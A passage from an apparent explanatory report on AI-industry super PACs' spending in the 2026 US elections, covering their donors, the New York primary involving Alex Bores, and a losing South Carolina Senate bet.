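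### What the two networks spent on the 2026 elections

Anthropic's opponents had similar sums to spend. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress.

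More than a quarter of that went on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters accepted the race argument.

Leading the Future did no better in November. It spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race, and the candidate lost. Most Republicans backed by either network lost close races. The spending could still influence policy, because a state legislator who saw what Bores faced may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk.
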